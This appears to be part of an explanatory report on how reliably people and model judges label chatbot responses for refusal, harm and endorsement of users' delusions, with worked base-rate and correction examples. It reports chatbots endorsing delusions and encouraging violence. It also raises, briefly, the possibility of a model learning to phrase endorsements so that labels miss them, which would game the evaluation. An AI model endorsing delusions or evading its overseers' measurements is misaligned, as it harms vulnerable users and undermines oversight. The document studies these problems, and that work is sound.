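Part of the gap in kappa between refusal and harmful responses may come from base rates. Harmful responses were probably the rarer label, since refusals are mostly harmless, and rarity lowers kappa. Comparing refusal with harmful prompts is fairer, because both labels should have been fairly common. The researchers deliberately mixed harmful with harmless prompts and refusals with compliant responses. If each label applied to half the items, pairs of annotators would have disagreed on 14% of refusal labels and about 22% of harmful-prompt labels.

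A relational label can therefore be more reliable than a harm label, but a clear target isn't the only possible reason. The instructions for refusal settled many difficult cases. Answering half of a request and declining the rest counted as refusal, while answering with a warning didn't. The instructions for harm listed broad categories and left anything else to annotators' common sense. The responses were probably also clearer than usual, because the researchers had told the models that wrote them either to refuse or to comply.

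Refusal is also narrower than endorsement, because it concerns only whether a response declines the request. "I can't help you get a weapon, but you're right that your neighbours are spying on you" refuses the request but confirms the user's belief. Under the WildGuard instructions, a response that answers the question while correcting a false assumption counts as compliance, even though it rejects something the user said.

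The harm label could also miss endorsement, because annotators had to judge the response without letting the prompt affect their answer. If a user insults an ethnic group and the chatbot replies "You're absolutely right", an annotator who followed the instruction strictly would call the reply harmless, because it contains nothing hateful by itself.

### Insults and cited sources

Labels for agreement with insults are among the least reliable. Alpha for stance was only 0.18 on the chatbot replies in ToxiChat, though some of those replies were incoherent. Evasive replies are another problem. *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, 2021) reports that chatbots built for safety tended to answer toxic comments by changing the subject. Such a reply neither endorses the insult nor objects to it. Annotators who could choose only "agrees"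 or "disagrees" would have to guess, so they need a separate option for avoiding the subject.

An attribution label records whether a cited source supports a statement. The annotator can put "According to this page" in front of the statement and check whether the result is true. Every annotator answers the same question, but they can still disagree because support comes in degrees. If a page reports that a drug shortened colds in one small trial and a chatbot citing it writes that the drug shortens colds, one annotator may label the statement as supported while another considers it an exaggeration.

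Related tasks suggest that this will cause disagreement. The annotators of *AraStance* at first had trouble separating articles that support a claim from those that only discuss it. In the textual-inference study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, agreement (alpha) started at 0.35 on deliberately difficult sentence pairs. Neither study used chatbot answers with citations, so their results are only indirect evidence. Even a reliable attribution label wouldn't show that the statement is true, because the source may be wrong.

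### When endorsements are rare

Labels with modest error rates can give badly wrong counts when the behaviour is rare. Sensitivity is the share of real endorsements that a label catches, and specificity is the share of other responses that it correctly leaves unflagged. If the true rate is π, the expected share of flagged responses is

q = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π).

Suppose 2% of responses endorse a delusion, and the label has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Among 10,000 responses, the label correctly flags 160 of the 200 endorsements and wrongly flags 490 of the other 9,800 responses. In total, it flags 6.5% of responses, and about a quarter of those flags are correct. The table shows results for other rates.

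| True rate | Flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | 64% |
| 2% | 6.5% | 25% |
| 1% | 5.75% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 5.0% | 0.16% |

If the true rate halves from 2% to 1%, the flagged rate falls only from 6.5% to 5.75%, because most flags are false alarms and the number of false alarms hardly changes. The last row is realistic for some problems. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A label with these error rates would produce about 500 flags for every message that showed such signs. OpenAI acknowledges it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of these cases.

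Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It solves the equation above for π:

π = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

A flagged rate of 6.5% gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015/0.75, or 2%. A flagged rate of 5.75% gives 1%.

The correction works only if sensitivity and specificity are known for the kind of responses being counted. At low rates, small errors in specificity change the result a lot. The same observed rate of 6.5% would imply a true rate of 0.7% if specificity were 94%, and 3.3% if it were 96%. To estimate a specificity of 95% to within one percentage point, researchers would need correct labels for about 1,800 responses that don't endorse anything. If they overestimate the false alarm rate, the formula can return a negative rate.

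The correction also assumes that labels can be right or wrong. If two careful annotators disagree about whether "I can see why it feels that way" endorses a delusion, sensitivity depends on whose reading is the standard. The definition of endorsement has to cover such cases before anyone can measure the errors. The correction also adjusts only the total, so it can't identify which flagged responses are real endorsements.

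### Checking a model judge against people

Companies can't have people read every conversation, so model judges assign most oversight labels. To validate a judge, researchers have people label a sample of responses without seeing the judge's labels, then compare those labels with the people's combined votes. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are more useful than overall agreement, because a judge that never flags anything is right 98% of the time when 2% of responses are endorsements.

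The choice of sample can greatly change the result. For each of 28 labels, Moore and colleagues checked ten messages drawn at random and ten that the model had marked as matches. The table compares results for the random half with those for the whole sample, using the majority vote of the three human annotators as the standard.

| Sample | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that people confirmed |
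|---|---|---|---|
| Random messages (280) | 76% | 88% | 39% |
| Random and marked messages together (560) | 96% | 69% | 61% |

Adding messages that the model had flagged to the sample brings in many of its hits and almost none of its misses, so the model appears to catch nearly everything. The random half of the sample represents the full logs better. In that half, the model flagged 17.5% of messages and people flagged 8.9%, so the model's uncorrected rate was about twice the human rate. But people found only 25 matches there, and the 95% interval for the model's sensitivity is about 57% to 89%. On 12 of those 25 matches, one of the three annotators had disagreed with the other two.

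These figures pool all 28 labels, which hides large differences between them. The model labelled 37.5% of chatbot messages as giving the user or their ideas grand significance. When people checked 13 of these messages, they confirmed the label for only four. If that share held throughout the logs, the true rate would be nearer 12%, though a sample of 13 gives a very rough estimate.

A model can label messages inaccurately even when human annotators largely agree on them. The three annotators were unanimous on 19 of the 20 messages for whether the chatbot facilitated violence, but they confirmed only three of the ten that the model had flagged. Moore and colleagues report that chatbots encouraged violence in a third of cases where users expressed violent thoughts, although one passage gives 17%. They checked all those user messages by hand, but the model labelled the chatbots' responses. The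 model may be more accurate in those conversations, where real encouragement is more common, but people still need to check the responses before anyone relies on either figure.

Human disagreement also limits what a close match with human labels can prove. Suppose 200 of 10,000 responses are endorsements, and the human majority catches 80% of them but wrongly marks 3% of the rest. That gives 160 correct endorsement labels and 294 false ones. A perfect judge scored against these labels would seem to catch only 160 of 454 endorsements, or 35%, and its kappa would be 0.47. A worse judge that made the same mistakes as the annotators would score higher.

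The same uncertainty affects the check by Cheng and colleagues. On the clear cases, the judge had a kappa of 0.70 with one student and 0.86 with the other, while the students had 0.67 with each other. If all three made independent errors, the judge would be the most accurate of them, with a kappa of roughly 0.95 against the correct labels. But the figures fit equally well if the judge tended to make the same errors as the second student. Researchers could test which explanation is right by having people discuss the disputed responses and record which readings they would still defend.

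Judges can also fail on new material. In the 2021 competition run by Zhang and colleagues, teams built software to rate chatbot replies and tested how well its ratings correlated with human ratings. One team led easily on the 14 development datasets, with an average correlation of 0.52, but averaged only 0.02 on five new datasets. Today's model judges are far more capable, but a judge validated on one chatbot's responses still needs a new check when the chatbot or its users change.

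### How much error each decision can bear

Researchers can rank models by how often they endorse without knowing the true rates. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model, a model that endorses more will also have a higher expected flagged rate. OpenAI's clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from a new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. Random disagreement among the clinicians would tend to shrink such a difference rather than create it.

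Labeling errors can distort a comparison between models when they affect one model more than another. Suppose model A endorses delusions bluntly in 4% of responses, and the label catches 80% of these. Model B endorses them in 6%, but hedges, and the label catches only 30%. If the label also wrongly flags 5% of each model's other responses, it flags 8% of A's responses in total and 6.5% of B's, so B looks better even though it endorses delusions more often. Researchers should therefore measure the label's sensitivity separately for each model, and treat a ranking as unsettled if it changes with how they count implicit endorsement, as it did for GPT-5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

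Tracking a trend requires error rates that stay constant over time, and much larger samples. Researchers would need about 2,300 responses from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1% with perfect labels, and about 16,000 with the imperfect label above.

If labeling error rates stay constant, an improvement usually looks smaller than it is. For example, if undesired responses fell from 20% to 7%, a drop of 65%, the flagged rate would fall from 20% to about 10%, a drop of 49%. An improvement can look larger than it is when the error rates change. If the true rate stayed at 20% but the chatbot learned to phrase its endorsements so that the share of them labeled correctly fell from 80% to 40%, the flagged rate would still drop from 20% to 12%.

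OpenAI's estimate that an update to GPT-5 reduced responses falling short of its guidelines by 65% to 80% calls for caution, because the company uses those guidelines both to teach the model and to track its performance. The model could therefore have learned what scores well. The clinicians' ratings offer some protection against this, although the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, not with the earlier GPT-5. OpenAI also warns that later measurements may not be comparable as its tools change. Having the same annotators relabel a fixed set of old responses alongside new ones would show whether the standard had changed.

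Labels need to be most accurate when a company uses them to act on a single conversation. When only a quarter of flags are right, a company that acted on all of them would be wrong three times out of four. If a reviewer with the same error rates as the judge read every flagged response and made independent mistakes, 84% of the responses flagged by both would be real endorsements. The two checks together would catch only 64% of all endorsements, though, and the gain in accuracy would be smaller if the reviewer and the judge misread the same phrases. Moore and colleagues had two people read every message that their model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. The readers confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts.

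Reviewers also need to see the conversation around the flagged message. OpenAI notes elsewhere that signs of risk can be spread across messages or hidden in ordinary conversation. For example, a chatbot that says "Yes, exactly" may be endorsing a delusion the user described an hour earlier.

How much labeling error is acceptable also depends on the action that follows. OpenAI moves some sensitive conversations to safer models, which does the user little harm if the flag was wrong. Suspending an account or contacting the police could do serious harm, so a person should read the whole conversation first.
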